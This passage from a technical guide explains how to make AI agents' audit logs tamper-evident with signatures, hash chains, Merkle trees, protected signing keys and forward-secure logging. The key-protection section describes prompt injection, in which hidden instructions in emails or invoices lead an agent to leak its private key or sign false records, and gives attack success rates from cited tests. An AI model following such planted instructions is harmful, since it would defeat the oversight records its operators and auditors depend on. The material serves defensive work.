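The verifier reads the key identifier, gets the matching public key from a source it trusts, and rebuilds the signed bytes from the record, leaving out the signature. It then computes Verify(public key, bytes, s), which returns only "valid" or "invalid". If the record contains hashes, the verifier also compares them with hashes of the stored originals.

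Suppose somebody changes the amount in record 3 from 9,400 to 940 but leaves s alone. The verifier now rebuilds these bytes:

```
{"amount":940,"currency":"EUR","event":"payment","record":3}
```

The signature belongs to the old bytes, so Verify returns "invalid". The result is different if the editor changes the payment order in separate storage, where record 3 holds only its hash:

| What somebody changes | Signature on record 3 | Comparison with the stored payment order |
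|---|---|---|
| The amount in record 3 | Invalid | Hash matches |
| The amount in the stored payment order | Valid | Hash differs |
| The stored payment order, and its hash in record 3 | Invalid | Hash matches |
| Only the spacing or the order of fields in record 3 | Valid | Hash matches |

An auditor who checks signatures but never compares the hashes would miss the change in the second row.

In Sahu's published test data, changing the user's name in a signed record from "alice" to "mallory" makes the signature check fail. Maxwell altered 200 signed records, and the software rejected all of them, as any correct implementation should. A failed check does not reveal which field changed, who changed it, or whether the cause was only an encoding mismatch. Sahu requires verifiers to report the position of every failure and never to skip a line they cannot read, since an attacker might have inserted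 it on purpose.

The most dangerous mistake is to take the public key from the record being checked. Microsoft's lesson puts the key next to the signature, and its sample code checks the signature with that key. An attacker could change the amount to 940, create a new pair of keys, sign the edited record and insert the new public key, and the sample code would accept the result. Farley calls a signature checked this way "strictly worse than no signature at all", because it gives false assurance. Sahu's format also includes the public key in every record, but the verifier must compare it with a copy from elsewhere. For example, a firm's auditor could ask for the public key at the start of the year and keep it.

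A signature protects only the fields it covers. Sahu allows extra fields outside the signature so that operators can add labels without breaking older verifiers. Someone could therefore add "approved by the finance director" to a record without invalidating its signature. Software that displays signed records should clearly show which fields the signature covers. In Farley's newer record layout, the signature covers every field of the record itself, which avoids the problem.

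### What Ed25519 guarantees

Farley, Sahu, Maxwell and Microsoft all use Ed25519, a signature method from 2011. It is based on an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding them. The private key yields a secret number a. Adding a fixed point B to itself a times gives the public key, A = aB. This is quick to compute, but nobody has published a practical way to compute a from A on an ordinary computer.

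To sign the bytes M, the signer:

- computes a one-time secret number r by hashing M together with a second secret from the private key;
- computes the point R = rB;
- computes h, a hash of R, A and M;
- computes S = r + ha, keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed large number.

The signature is the pair (R, S). The verifier recomputes h and checks whether SB = R + hA. This holds for a genuine signature because SB = rB + haB, where rB = R and aB = A. If someone changes the amount from 9,400 to 940, M and h change, and the two sides no longer match. Producing a matching S for the new h would require the secret number a.

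Without the private key, nobody can feasibly make a valid signature on a new record, even after seeing millions of signed ones. This guarantee holds only if the private key has stayed secret, the elliptic-curve problem is hard (which nobody has proved), the hash function is sound, the software has no relevant bugs, and the verifier has the right public key. It does not cover the accuracy of the time in the record, which comes from the signer's clock.

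Ed25519 computes its one-time number, r, from the record, so it does not need a new random number for each signature. Sharif uses ECDSA, in which this number is usually random. If a signer uses the same number for two different records, anyone who has both signatures can calculate the private key. Sony made this mistake with the PlayStation 3, and in 2010 hackers showed that they could recover the key Sony used to sign software. Programmers can avoid the problem in ECDSA too, by computing the number from the record.

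A large enough quantum computer could calculate the private key from the public key with either method, and its owner could then forge records with any past date. Farley therefore recommends ML-DSA-65, a newer method designed to resist quantum computers, for new systems. The risk matters most for logs that have to serve as evidence decades from now. Hashes would be much less vulnerable to such a computer than either of the older signing methods.

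### Signatures compared with MACs

Kodathala's aiAuthZ, described in July 2026, is a gateway that allows or blocks an agent's use of tools. It uses a MAC rather than a signature to authenticate every message a user sends to the agent. The MAC covers the user, the session, a hash of the message, the time, and a nonce (a random value used only once). The gateway rejects any message that has a timestamp outside a 300-second window or repeats an earlier nonce.

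A MAC takes less computation and time than a signature, but an outsider who distrusts the operator cannot tell whether the gateway, which also has the user's key, forged the record. For such disputes, Kodathala recommends signatures with a separate private key for each user. The speed of a MAC makes little difference to most agents, because the calls to language models in Kodathala's tests took between 1.1 and 12.5 seconds, far longer than making either a MAC or a signature.

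People often use "signed" for both digital signatures and message authentication codes (MACs). Kodathala describes the gateway's QR-code receipts as signed, but they contain a MAC. A buyer can find out which a product uses by asking what an auditor needs to check a record. If the auditor needs a secret key, the product uses MACs.

A signature does not fully solve the problem either if the operator holds the private key. The firm could change record 3 to 940 euros, sign it again and give the auditor a record that passes every check. A signature becomes more useful than a MAC once the auditor has a copy. If the firm later shows the tax office a different record 3, the auditor can produce two versions signed by the firm, which only the firm could have made unless somebody stole its key. With MACs, the firm could answer that the auditor forged one of the versions, since the auditor had the key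 too.

### Three drafts for agent records

Sharif, Farley and Sahu have each submitted their format to the IETF as an individual Internet-Draft, which is not a standard. Anyone can submit one, and it expires after six months unless its author renews it. Sharif marks the Agent Audit Trail as intended for the standards track, but authors choose that label themselves, and it doesn't mean the IETF has approved the plan.

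| | Sharif | Farley | Sahu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 01, 19 August 2026 | 03, August 2026 | 00, 16 August 2026 |
| Expires | 19 February 2027 | 2 March 2027 | 17 February 2027 |
| Required fields | Twelve, including the agent and its version, the session, the action and its outcome, a trust level, and a link to the previous record | Type, time and issuer; for a policy decision also the tool and the verdict | Record identifier, kind of action, details, success or failure, time, public key |
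| Signature | Optional (ECDSA) | Required (Ed25519 by default) | Required (Ed25519) |
| Who signs | The agent, or preferably an independent recorder at higher trust levels | The issuer, typically a proxy between the agent and its tools | The software beside the agent that allows or blocks its actions |
| Byte rules | RFC 8785 | RFC 8785 | Sahu's own |

An operator could follow the format in Sharif's draft without signing anything. Each record would still contain a hash of the previous one, but anyone who can rewrite the whole log can also compute new hashes. A claim to follow the draft therefore does not show that a log's records are signed.

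The drafts would also preserve different facts about the invoice payment. Farley's receipt for a policy decision shows that the payment tool was allowed to run, but not that it ran. It would also omit the amount, because Farley bans tool arguments from receipts. Farley's separate receipt type for spending requires the amount, but it records permission to spend, so the auditor would need another receipt to show that the payment went through. Farley describes such a receipt but does not define a type for it. In Sharif's format, the record of a tool call must contain a hash of the parameters, so the auditor would need the stored parameters to learn the amount. Sahu's details field can hold the amount itself, although Sahu advises operators to record identifiers and hashes rather than sensitive content.

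Which program signs a record matters at least as much as what it signs. If the agent's own process has the key, an instruction hidden in an invoice might get the agent to sign a false record. Sahu and Farley avoid this by giving the key to other software, and Maxwell's program removes the key from the settings it passes to the tools it starts. Sharif's draft recommends an independent recorder with its own key, but elsewhere tells verifiers to use the agent's public key. A verifier that followed that instruction literally would reject the independent recorder's records.

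IETF's *AGTP-LOG* (2026), another draft, gives the signing key to the platform that runs the log. An agent cannot forge its own records, but the platform can, and it will also sign any record that someone altered before the platform received it. A signature by the service the agent called, such as a bank, would add evidence outside the operator's control.

None of the three formats has become the clear standard. Sahu cites seven other drafts that define records of agents' actions, including Sharif's and Farley's. Farley lists eleven implementations, but eight come from Farley's own company and project, and the other three (from Microsoft, Amazon and the Linux Foundation) don't produce signed receipts. An operator who picks a format now should keep the exact version of the draft with the log, because later auditors will need that version's byte rules to check old signatures.

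### What separate signatures miss

Each of these signatures covers only one record, unless the record contains a link to its neighbours. If somebody deletes record 2, the policy check, the signatures on records 1, 3 and 4 remain valid. If somebody swaps records 2 and 3, every signature remains valid. The times in the records may reveal the swap, but not reliably, because several events can fall within the same millisecond and clocks sometimes jump.

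An attacker can also replay a genuine record by copying it to a place where it does not belong. Suppose the agent paid today's invoice without a policy check. Somebody could copy the "allow" record for last week's invoice, including its signature, and insert it in the log before today's payment. The signature would still be valid because the harness made it. An auditor can detect the replay only if the signed fields identify the invoice or the run, and the auditor checks that they match the payment.

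The drafts only partly protect against replay. Farley requires neither a nonce nor a sequence number. Farley suggests rejecting receipts more than 24 hours old when they are presented as proof of a current permission, but an auditor examining last year's log cannot apply that limit. Sharif makes the nonce optional. A nonce or a unique record number reveals a second copy of a record within the same log, but not a record copied from another log.

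Signing a sequence number with each record would help an auditor detect deletions. If the numbers jump from 1 to 3, the auditor knows that something is missing. Sequence numbers would not reveal truncation, such as the loss of record 4 when it is the last one. Sahu lists them as an open question for a later version.

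## Linking records so that deletions and reordering show

The harness can include a hash of the previous record in each new one, forming a hash chain. This exposes deletions and swaps that signing each record separately would miss.

### A hash chain over the invoice log

Each hash in the chain covers one record and the hash before it: h(i) = H(record i, h(i−1)). The chain starts from a fixed value, h(0). For the invoice log, this gives:

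```
h(1) = H(record 1, h(0))    the agent reads the invoice
h(2) = H(record 2, h(1))    the payment passes a policy check
h(3) = H(record 3, h(2))    the agent pays 9,400 euros
h(4) = H(record 4, h(3))    the agent emails a confirmation
```

The harness stores each record with its own hash and the hash of the previous record. A verifier recomputes each record's own hash, then checks that the stored previous hash matches the hash of the record before it.

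| What somebody does | What the verifier finds |
|---|---|
| Changes the amount in record 3 | Record 3 no longer gives h(3) |
| Changes the amount and stores a new h(3) | Record 4 still contains the old h(3) |
| Deletes record 2 | Record 3 contains h(2), but now follows record 1, which has h(1) |
| Swaps records 2 and 3 | Records 2, 3 and 4 all contain the wrong previous hash |

The chain also exposes a replayed record. If somebody copies last week's "allow" record into today's log, the copy still contains the hash of the record that preceded it last week, which won't match the record before it today.

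Anyone who can rewrite the whole log can still change record 3 and then recompute h(3) and h(4). *BioFirewall*, a 2026 paper about a system that screens genetic designs by AI agents, acknowledges this limit. One administrator controls both the system's log and its verifier, so the chain detects accidents and tampering by ordinary users but not a rewrite by that administrator.

If the harness signs each record together with the previous hash, an editor without the private key cannot repair the links after a change. A firm that holds the key can still rebuild the chain from record 3 onwards, but the new chain will end in a different h(4), so anyone who kept the old h(4) will notice.

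### When the end of the log is missing

If somebody deletes record 4, records 1 to 3 still form a valid chain, because no later record contains h(4).

The newest records can also disappear by accident. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested a service that decides whether an agent's tool calls may run and adds each decision to a hash chain in a database. Shaw crashed the database five times while it was set to confirm records before writing them to disk. Seven decisions that clients had already received were lost, at least one in each crash, yet all five chains passed verification. Shaw could detect the loss only because the test clients had kept their own lists of the decisions. When the database wrote each record to disk before confirming it, five similar crashes lost none.

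If a log stores older check values unencrypted alongside the latest one, an intruder can delete the newest records and hide the deletion by reinstating an older value as the current one. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes this weakness in KennyLoggings, an earlier system that stores an unencrypted check value with every record. The paper's own system, Nitro, encrypts the values it stores.

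Sequence numbers also help diagnose errors in a chain. Kodathala's verifier, for example, reports a gap in the numbers, a wrong previous hash and a changed record as different errors. Sequence numbers reveal deletions at the end of a log only if the auditor knows from another source how far the log went. The verifier in *BioFirewall* therefore accepts a record count and latest hash kept elsewhere.

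After the email, the harness could write and sign a fifth, closing record stating that the run is over and that four records precede it. If a finished run has no closing record, the auditor should ask why. Its absence doesn't prove tampering, because a crash can also prevent the harness from writing it.

Agents that run for weeks need a more frequent record, such as a heartbeat, which the harness writes at fixed intervals even when nothing happens. With one heartbeat a minute, a log that the firm exports at noon should not end at 11:20. An intruder can still remove the last few seconds of records without leaving a noticeable gap.

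An intruder may also delete the end of the log and let the harness keep writing. If the harness reads the latest hash from the log file, its next record will link correctly to record 3 and take the number 4. If it keeps the latest hash in memory, its next record will contain h(4), which exposes the deletion. Heartbeats help in both cases if the deleted stretch is longer than a minute, because the timestamps will then jump.

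### Tool calls that run at the same time

A chain puts records in a single order, but agents often call several tools at once. Suppose the invoice agent pays two suppliers at the same time. If two parts of the harness both read h(2) as the latest hash and each add a record, the chain splits in two, and a verifier will report a break even though nobody has tampered with the log.

The usual remedy is to let only one record join the chain at a time. The security framework for AI assistants described in *enclawed* (2026) puts new records in a queue. Shaw's service locks the database entry that holds the latest hash until it has stored the new record. Waiting for the lock limits speed. In Shaw's tests on one laptop, 16 writers sharing a chain added about 77 records a second, while 16 writers with a chain each added a total of about 215 records a second.

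A queue sets the order of the records, which may differ from the order of the events. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, demonstrates the problem in LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents. Its tool runner starts several calls at once but returns the results in the order the model requested them, so the transcript does not show which call took effect first. Bindschaedler and colleagues number all records in one sequence but can also label calls that ran at the same time, so that an auditor knows not to rely too much on their order.

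If it matters which event led to which, the harness should record that explicitly. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) recommends a gateway that numbers events, links them by hash, and lets an event refer to an earlier one. The payment record could refer to record 2 as the check that permitted the payment.

A single queue becomes awkward when many agents run on different machines. *AEP* (2026), a proposed protocol for communication between agents, arranges signed records in a graph, where a record can link to several earlier ones. Each agent also keeps a logical clock, a counter that it increases with every event and raises above the number in any message it receives. A reply therefore always has a higher number than the message it answers, even if the two machines' ordinary clocks disagree. However, an event with a higher number may be unrelated to one with a lower number. AEP also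 numbers each agent's records separately, so two different records from the same agent with the same number reveal a conflict.

### Merkle trees and short proofs

Checking a single record in a hash chain is slow because the auditor needs data for every later record to connect it to the latest hash. According to Crosby and Wallach, this takes an average of 40 million hashes, or about 800 megabytes, in a log of 80 million records. They proposed a log based on a Merkle tree, which needs far less data.

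For the invoice log, the tree looks like this:

```
                 root
              /        \
          b12            b34
         /   \          /   \
       a1     a2      a3     a4
       |      |       |      |
    record 1  record 2  record 3  record 4
```

The hashes a1 to a4 each cover one record. Hashing them in pairs gives b12 = H(a1, a2) and b34 = H(a3, a4), and hashing those two together gives root = H(b12, b34). Changing any record changes every hash above it, including the root.

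An inclusion proof shows that a particular record is in the log. Suppose the auditor has record 3 and a root from a source it trusts. The operator supplies a4 and b12. The auditor computes a3 from the record, combines it with a4 to get b34, combines b12 with b34, and compares the result with the trusted root. The operator does not have to reveal the other three records.

The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and each extra level doubles the number of records the tree can hold. Twenty levels hold up to 2^20 = 1,048,576 records, so a proof for one of a million records needs about 20 hashes. At the usual 32 bytes each, that is 640 bytes. Crosby and Wallach's proofs for 80 million records averaged 3,100 bytes, partly because they also contained data for searching the log.

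A consistency proof shows that a newer log contains an older one unchanged. Suppose the auditor saved the root when the log had three records, which was H(b12, a3). Now the log has four records and a new root. The operator sends b12, a3 and a4, and the auditor makes two calculations:

- H(b12, a3) must equal the saved root.
- H(b12, H(a3, a4)) must equal the new root.

If both match, the first three records are the same in both versions and record 4 comes after them, so the auditor can replace the saved root with the new one. If the operator had changed record 2 in the meantime, b12 would be different, so no single value of b12 would satisfy both equations.

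None of this works unless auditors keep old roots. Otherwise, as transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* points out, an operator could change a record, recalculate the whole tree and present the new root as the only one that ever existed. An operator could also change a record without updating any hashes, and a reader who did not request an inclusion proof would not notice.

Crosby and Wallach argue that a log stops being tamper-evident if the operator knows nobody will check a particular root. They suggest that auditors check a random selection of roots, which would almost certainly expose an operator who tampered regularly. Random checks are much less likely to catch a single change. If auditors check one root in a hundred, an operator who tampers under 300 different roots has about a 5% chance of escaping detection, but one who tampers only once has a 99% chance.

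### Deleting old records on purpose

Operators sometimes have to delete records, for example when a retention period ends or a customer requests it. Deleting a whole record breaks the chain, so Kodathala's gateway deletes only the encrypted content and keeps the rest of the record. The chain remains valid because it covers a hash of the content, not the encrypted content itself. The gateway also adds a record of the deletion.

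A Merkle tree lets an operator delete whole records and prove that it deleted only those it was allowed to. In Crosby and Wallach's method, each record that must stay carries a flag. A hash higher up the tree is flagged if anything below it is, and the tree protects the flags as well as the records. The operator can delete any unflagged branch and keep only its top hash. If an auditor later requests a deleted record, the operator shows that it belonged to an unflagged branch. Auditors must finish any consistency checks that depend on those records before the deletion, because the operator can't produce the proofs afterwards.

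### Signing every record or signing a batch

A root covers many records, so one signature on it can protect them all. Crosby and Wallach's test machine handled 1,750 records a second when it signed after every record, and signatures took up 83% of its processing time. They estimated that signing once for every 16 records would raise the rate to about 17,000 records a second.

Signing records in batches makes individual records less convenient to check. If the harness signs every record, an auditor can check record 3 with only the record, its signature and the public key. If it signs only the root of a 100-record batch, the auditor needs the record, the public key, the signed root and about seven hashes, and must wait until the batch is complete. An operator can do both, so that each record is signed from the start and the batch root later fixes the number of records.

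CloudTrail, which logs activity in a customer's Amazon Web Services (AWS) account, signs its logs in batches. According to AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure*, the service produces an hourly digest file that lists the log files delivered in that hour, with a hash of each, and includes the hash and signature of the previous digest. AWS signs the digest with its own private key, so the customer's administrators cannot forge one. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that this is less useful in a dispute with AWS itself.

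CloudTrail also produces a digest after an hour without activity, as a heartbeat, and delivers a final digest when someone stops the logging. A customer can check the files with a command that works backwards from the newest digest and reports any digest or log file that is missing or changed. Each hash covers a whole log file, so a mismatch does not show which record someone changed.

AWS warns that the command checks only log files that a digest lists. If somebody adds a forged log file to the same storage, the command will not report an error. An auditor who doubts a particular file has to request the full list of checked files and see whether the file is on it.

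An insider can also switch the digests off. In an example from AWS, a customer disables them at noon on 2 January and re-enables them at noon on 10 January. No digest covers the log files from those eight days, and the new chain has no link to the old one. The auditor can see the gap but cannot check the files in it. The chain may also look broken for a while without any tampering, because digests may arrive out of order after a delivery fault.

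### Records that are waiting for their batch

Batch signing leaves the newest records unsigned until the harness computes and signs the batch's root. The risk depends on when the harness hashes the records. If it reads them back from a file at the end of the batch, an intruder can change 9,400 euros to 4,900 beforehand, and the signed root will cover the false amount. If it hashes each record immediately and keeps the hashes in memory, a change to the file alone will show. CloudTrail's check detects any change made to a log file after delivery, so the customer's staff cannot edit the file unnoticed before the hourly digest is produced.

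Even a very short delay can give an attacker time to alter a record. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments in which attackers who had just gained full control of a machine altered records of their own break-in while those records were still in a queue. Nitro therefore computes a check value as soon as each event occurs.

Immediate hashing does not stop somebody from deleting the newest records. In logs exported from Shaw's service, up to several hundred records at a time were not yet under a signed root, and a database administrator could have removed them. Smaller batches reduce the exposure. At one record a second, a batch of 100 leaves records exposed for up to 100 seconds, and a batch of 1,000 for about 17 minutes. But an agent that produces ten records a day would take ten days to fill a batch of 100, so the harness should also seal a batch after a fixed time.

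### How well this worked in Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues measured what each layer of protection adds. Their system, Agent Flight Recorder, links all records in a hash chain and builds a Merkle tree over every 100 records. It then computes a hash for each batch, R(t) = H(M(t), R(t−1)), where M(t) is the Merkle root of batch t and R(t−1) is the hash for the previous batch, so deleting a whole batch also breaks a link. The full version signs each R(t), but not individual records, and publishes it on a blockchain. Placing a checkpoint outside the operator's control in this way is called anchoring.

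For the test, they generated a log of 10,000 artificial records and carried out each attack at ten positions, eight spread through the log and two at the last two records. The table shows how often the verifier detected each attack.

| Attack | No chain | Hash chain | Chain and batches | Chain, batches and anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a record | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete a record | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
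| Swap two records | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Show two versions | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The verifier raised no false alarms. The chain alone missed edits and deletions only at the last record, because no later record contains its hash. With batches, the verifier caught these changes too, because the system had stored a hash of that record when it sealed the last batch. The verifier detected the two-version attacks only by comparing the logs with the anchored values.

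The 90% means that the chain detected attacks at nine out of ten positions tested. An operator should not expect that rate in practice, because it depends on which positions were chosen. If the attacks had been at random positions, the chain would have missed about one in 10,000. An attacker who knew the weakness would have picked the last record every time.

The 100% result for batches also depends on the set-up. Ten thousand records fill exactly 100 batches, so every record was in a sealed batch when the attacks began. In a log of 10,050 records, only the chain would have protected the last 50. The simulated attacker also seems not to have changed the later hashes or the sealed batches. An attacker who could recompute everything would have defeated both the chain and the batches, since neither was signed without the anchoring step.

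The artificial workload matters less here than it would in a test of speed, because altering a record changes its hash whether the record describes a real payment or an invented one. Each detection figure comes from a single run, but repeating the same attack on the same log would give the same result. A more informative test would use an attacker who adapts to the defences.

Bindschaedler and colleagues also say that detecting truncation after a break-in requires a copy of the log on another machine. An intruder who controls the host can delete the newest records and any unpublished hashes of them, leaving a shorter log that passes every check. A central store that receives each record promptly can hold that copy.

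## Protecting the signing key

Someone who steals the signing key can edit record 3, sign it again and rebuild the rest of the chain, just as the firm itself can. Only a copy of h(4) made before the edit would expose the change.

An intruder who copies the key can sign false records anywhere, even after the operator has cleaned up the machine. If the intruder can only send requests to the program or device holding the key, they can get false records signed until the operator shuts them out. The key's storage therefore has to limit both copying and false requests.

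### Where to keep the key

| Where the key is | Who can copy it | Who can get a false record signed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's process | The agent, its tools, malware under the same user account, administrators | All of them |
| The harness, under its own user account | Administrators, and anyone who takes over the harness | The same people |
| A gateway on another machine | The gateway's administrators | The gateway's administrators |
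| The operating system's kernel | Usually anyone with administrator rights on the machine | The same people |
| A hardware security module | Nobody, unless the device has a flaw or someone attacks it physically | Any program that can open a signing session |
| An attested enclave | Nobody outside the enclave, unless the hardware or the code has a flaw | Whoever supplies the enclave's input |

Many agents keep their keys in plain files, settings or memory. In *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, Sambrook and Sovio (2026) point out that any tool the agent can call can read the same files as the agent. An instruction hidden in an email can therefore make the agent read the key and send it to an attacker. They cite OpenClaw, a widely used agent framework that lost private keys to such an email in under five minutes in early 2026. Password vaults offer limited protection, because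 the vault releases the key when the program needs to sign, and anyone who can read that program's memory can then copy it.

Malware can also search for keys. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a 2025 attack in which malicious versions of a software package collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. The malware used AI programs already installed on the machines to look for credentials.

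The harness is a natural place to sign records because it handles the policy checks, tool calls and replies. Moving the key there helps only if the harness runs under a different user account from the agent's tools. Even then, an attacker who takes over the harness also gets the key.

A gateway on another machine signs records of the calls that pass through it. The agent cannot read the key or obtain a record of a call it never made, though it can make a real call with misleading contents. The operator's staff usually run the gateway, so it offers little protection against the operator. Figuera found this arrangement in several competing systems. One of them, Pipelock, offers a signer that runs beside the agent, and its developers plan a version run by an independent third party.

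The kernel is the core of the operating system, and ordinary programs cannot read its memory. It can record file access and network connections even when an agent bypasses its harness. However, it usually cannot read encrypted messages, so the payment of 9,400 euros would appear only as data sent to the bank. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes signing every agent action with a key protected by a trusted kernel, but leaves security proofs and performance tests to later papers.

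A hardware security module (HSM) is a device that creates keys and signs data internally, so the private key never leaves it. Many computers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a smaller chip that serves similar purposes. Neither device can detect whether a request reflects the operator's wishes or an instruction hidden in a document such as an invoice. Sambrook and Sovio tested defences against such hidden instructions on agents that read documents containing them. The attacks succeeded 18.1% of the time without the defences and in none of 144 attempts with them.

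The most reliable defence tested was to register the hash of the approved document before the agent started reading, and refuse to sign anything else. If nobody had registered a hash, a person had to approve the request. Another defence used a language model to judge whether each request matched the user's intent, but the model approved a substitute document with a plausible name in all 60 trials.

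These defences work for contracts and code, which somebody can approve in advance. They are less useful for audit records, because nobody can register the hash of the bank's reply before the bank sends it, and approving thousands of records by hand is impractical. The program that requests signatures should therefore observe the events itself rather than rely on the agent's description of them.

An HSM that signs whatever it receives would also let an intruder re-sign an edited record 3 and every later record. Some devices can run a small program that keeps the record count and the latest hash and includes both in everything the device signs. An intruder could still add false records at the end of the log but could not give a new record the position of an old one.

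In Ganesan's design, a separate program called the authenticator keeps the agent's login keys in secure hardware and writes a record whenever it approves or refuses a request to a service. The agent cannot log in without the authenticator, so actions that need a login leave a record. The authenticator signs these records with a separate evidence key. Some actions, such as editing a local file, need no login, so the authenticator relies on the harness to report them and labels them as reported by the harness.

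Nobody has built the full system yet. Ganesan acknowledges that most desktop operating systems cannot prove which process requested a signature. The authenticator is meant to accept requests only from processes it started, but an administrator can defeat this check.

An enclave is a part of a processor that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine and from its administrators. *AI Identity* (2026) describes remote attestation, in which an enclave gives an outside verifier cryptographic proof that it is running specific, unmodified code. Ganesan proposes that keys for agents in the cloud be released only after such a check. *CUSTOS* (Paccagnella, Datta and colleagues, 2020) uses enclaves to make operating-system logs tamper-evident.

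If only the signing code is in the enclave, an administrator can send it a false event and receive a valid signature. Running the harness in the enclave too makes this harder and can provide some evidence that the log is complete. Enclaves also depend on tamper-resistant hardware, and Yavuz, Ning and Reiter (2012) argue in *Efficient, Compromise Resilient and Append-Only Cryptographic Schemes for Secure Audit Logging* that operators cannot assume that every machine has such hardware or that it has no bugs.

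Auditors should find out what kind of storage protected a key. Ganesan proposes four levels: software keys, a system key store without hardware isolation, dedicated secure hardware, and an enclave that also isolates the agent's code. The authenticator would include the level in each signed request, and a service could, for example, refuse to let an agent publish software unless its key had at least the third level of protection.

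### Forward security

Forward security means that a thief who steals the current key cannot forge earlier records. Bellare and Yee defined this property for audit logs in 1997. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes a scheme that replaces the key after every record. The scheme derives each new key from the previous one with a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and then erases the old key.

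The machine that writes the log and a trusted machine elsewhere both start with a secret key, A(1). For the first three records of the invoice log, with z(i) as the check value of record i, the steps are:

```
Step 1: z(1) = MAC(A(1), h(1));   A(2) = H(A(1));   erase A(1)
Step 2: z(2) = MAC(A(2), h(2));   A(3) = H(A(2));   erase A(2)
Step 3: z(3) = MAC(A(3), h(3));   A(4) = H(A(3));   erase A(3)
```

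Suppose a thief takes over the machine at the start of step 3 and finds A(3) in its memory. To change the amount due in record 1, the thief needs a new z(1), which requires A(1), and getting A(1) from A(3) would mean reversing H twice. The trusted machine still has A(1), so it can compute all the later keys and check every record. But the thief can also compute A(4), A(5) and so on, and so can forge record 3 and everything after it.

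If the thief arrives after the machine has written record 3 but before it has replaced A(3), record 3 is unprotected too, and the same gap exists for every other record.

The thief can delete record 2 but cannot write a valid replacement for it. The thief has a better chance by cutting the log off after record 1, because what remains is valid. However, Schneier and Kelsey require every log to end with a closing record, and writing one as record 2 would need A(2), which no longer exists. The trusted machine would therefore detect that the log never closed properly. While a log is still open, its length alone does not reveal a truncation, and Yavuz and colleagues count the scheme among those vulnerable to truncation.

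In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, the logging machine sends its starting key to the trusted machine when the log begins, so an intruder who later deletes the entire log cannot pretend it never existed.

Their scheme also encrypts each record with a key derived from A(i) and the record's type. The trusted machine can give a compliance officer keys that decrypt policy-check records but not payment records. The officer cannot forge records with those keys, because nobody can compute A(i) from them.

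Schneier and Kelsey state that no security measure can protect records written after a takeover. Their scheme also requires that old keys are actually erased. If a nightly backup or a virtual machine snapshot contains the first key, A(1), a thief who finds it can forge the whole log. Forward security protects the operator against intruders, but it does little to protect outsiders against the operator, who can save A(1) on the first day.

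Schneier and Kelsey intended their scheme for machines without a constant, reliable connection to a trusted machine. A machine with such a connection can send each record there as it writes it. Most agents run on machines that are almost always online, so forward security mainly protects records during network failures and in the moments before the forwarder sends them.

### Versions that outsiders can check

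Because Schneier and Kelsey's scheme uses MACs, anyone who can check a log without help can also forge it. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) uses public-key cryptography to separate creating a log from verifying it, so a verifier can't forge entries. Yavuz and colleagues give the example of a listed company's accounts, which present and future shareholders need to check. A public-key scheme also removes the need for a trusted server that must be online whenever someone checks a log.

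A simple way to protect the signing key is to change it every hour. At noon, for example, the harness creates a new key pair, signs the new public key with the old private key, and erases the old private key. A thief who breaks in at 12:30 can forge records from noon onwards, but not records from 11:30. An auditor who has the first public key can follow the signatures from one public key to the next.

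Changing keys after every record would also protect the records since noon, but it would create more work for the harness and the auditor. In earlier public-key schemes, the number of slow calculations needed to verify a log grew with the number of records. LogFAS, the scheme by Yavuz and colleagues, combines the signatures so that verification takes a small, fixed number of slow calculations plus some quick hashing for each record. With LogFAS, an auditor needs only two public keys, however many machines write logs.

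In return, a central key service must prepare private keys for a fixed maximum number of records before logging starts, and each machine must store its own set. Whoever runs that service could forge records, so the operator should not run it if outsiders need to rely on the log. For an agent that produces a few thousand records a day, changing an ordinary Ed25519 key every hour is probably more practical.

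### The interval before a record is protected

Forward security protects a record only once the machine has computed its check value and replaced the key. On Linux, the kernel puts each event in a queue, and a separate program writes it to the log later. *Logging to the Danger Zone* (Paccagnella, Liao and colleagues, 2020) reports a delay of 25 to 250 milliseconds. During this delay, an attacker who gains administrator rights can alter the records of the break-in.

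Attackers can take over a machine while its logging system is still holding records of the attack. In *Sealing the Window*, Mishra and Sekar tested published exploits for three recent Linux vulnerabilities, and all of them gained administrator rights within 15 milliseconds. Most logging systems are slowest under heavy load, but they found that eAudit could hold records for several seconds when there was little to do, because it waited for its buffers to fill.

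Paccagnella and colleagues designed KennyLoggings to close this gap. When an event occurs, the kernel creates the record and attaches a MAC before putting the record in the queue. It uses a new key for each record and erases the old one. By the time an exploit succeeds, the records of its earlier steps already have MACs that the attacker cannot recreate. The attacker can still delete those records, but an auditor can detect that they are missing.

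To save time, KennyLoggings computes 200,000 keys in advance, which take up 3.2 megabytes of kernel memory. These keys are for future records, so an attacker who steals them after a break-in can't use them to forge older ones. But *Faster Yet Safer* (Hoang, Wu and Yuan) points out that so much secret data is a target for side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing. An attacker who obtained the keys before breaking in could forge the records of the break-in.

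Hoang and colleagues reduced the secret data to 48 bytes in their own system, QuickLog2. It also replaces the separate MACs with one combined value, T, which it updates after each record:

```
new T = old T XOR MAC(key i, record i)
```

XOR combines two values bit by bit, and applying the same value twice cancels it out. To delete record 4 unnoticed, an attacker would have to cancel its MAC from T, which requires a key the system has already erased. Combining the values in a different order gives the same result, so this method would miss swapped records if they shared a key. QuickLog2 avoids this by using a different key for every record.

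If the check on a single combined value fails, the auditor knows that somebody changed the log but not where. Nitro, the 2025 system by Zhao and colleagues, therefore periodically saves an encrypted copy of the combined value. The auditor finds the latest copy that still matches the records and can rely on everything up to that point. Nitro also gives each processor core its own key and combined value, so that cores don't have to wait for each other. On a machine with 36 logical cores, this takes 1.2 kilobytes of secret data. Zhao and colleagues measured much lower overhead than in earlier systems.

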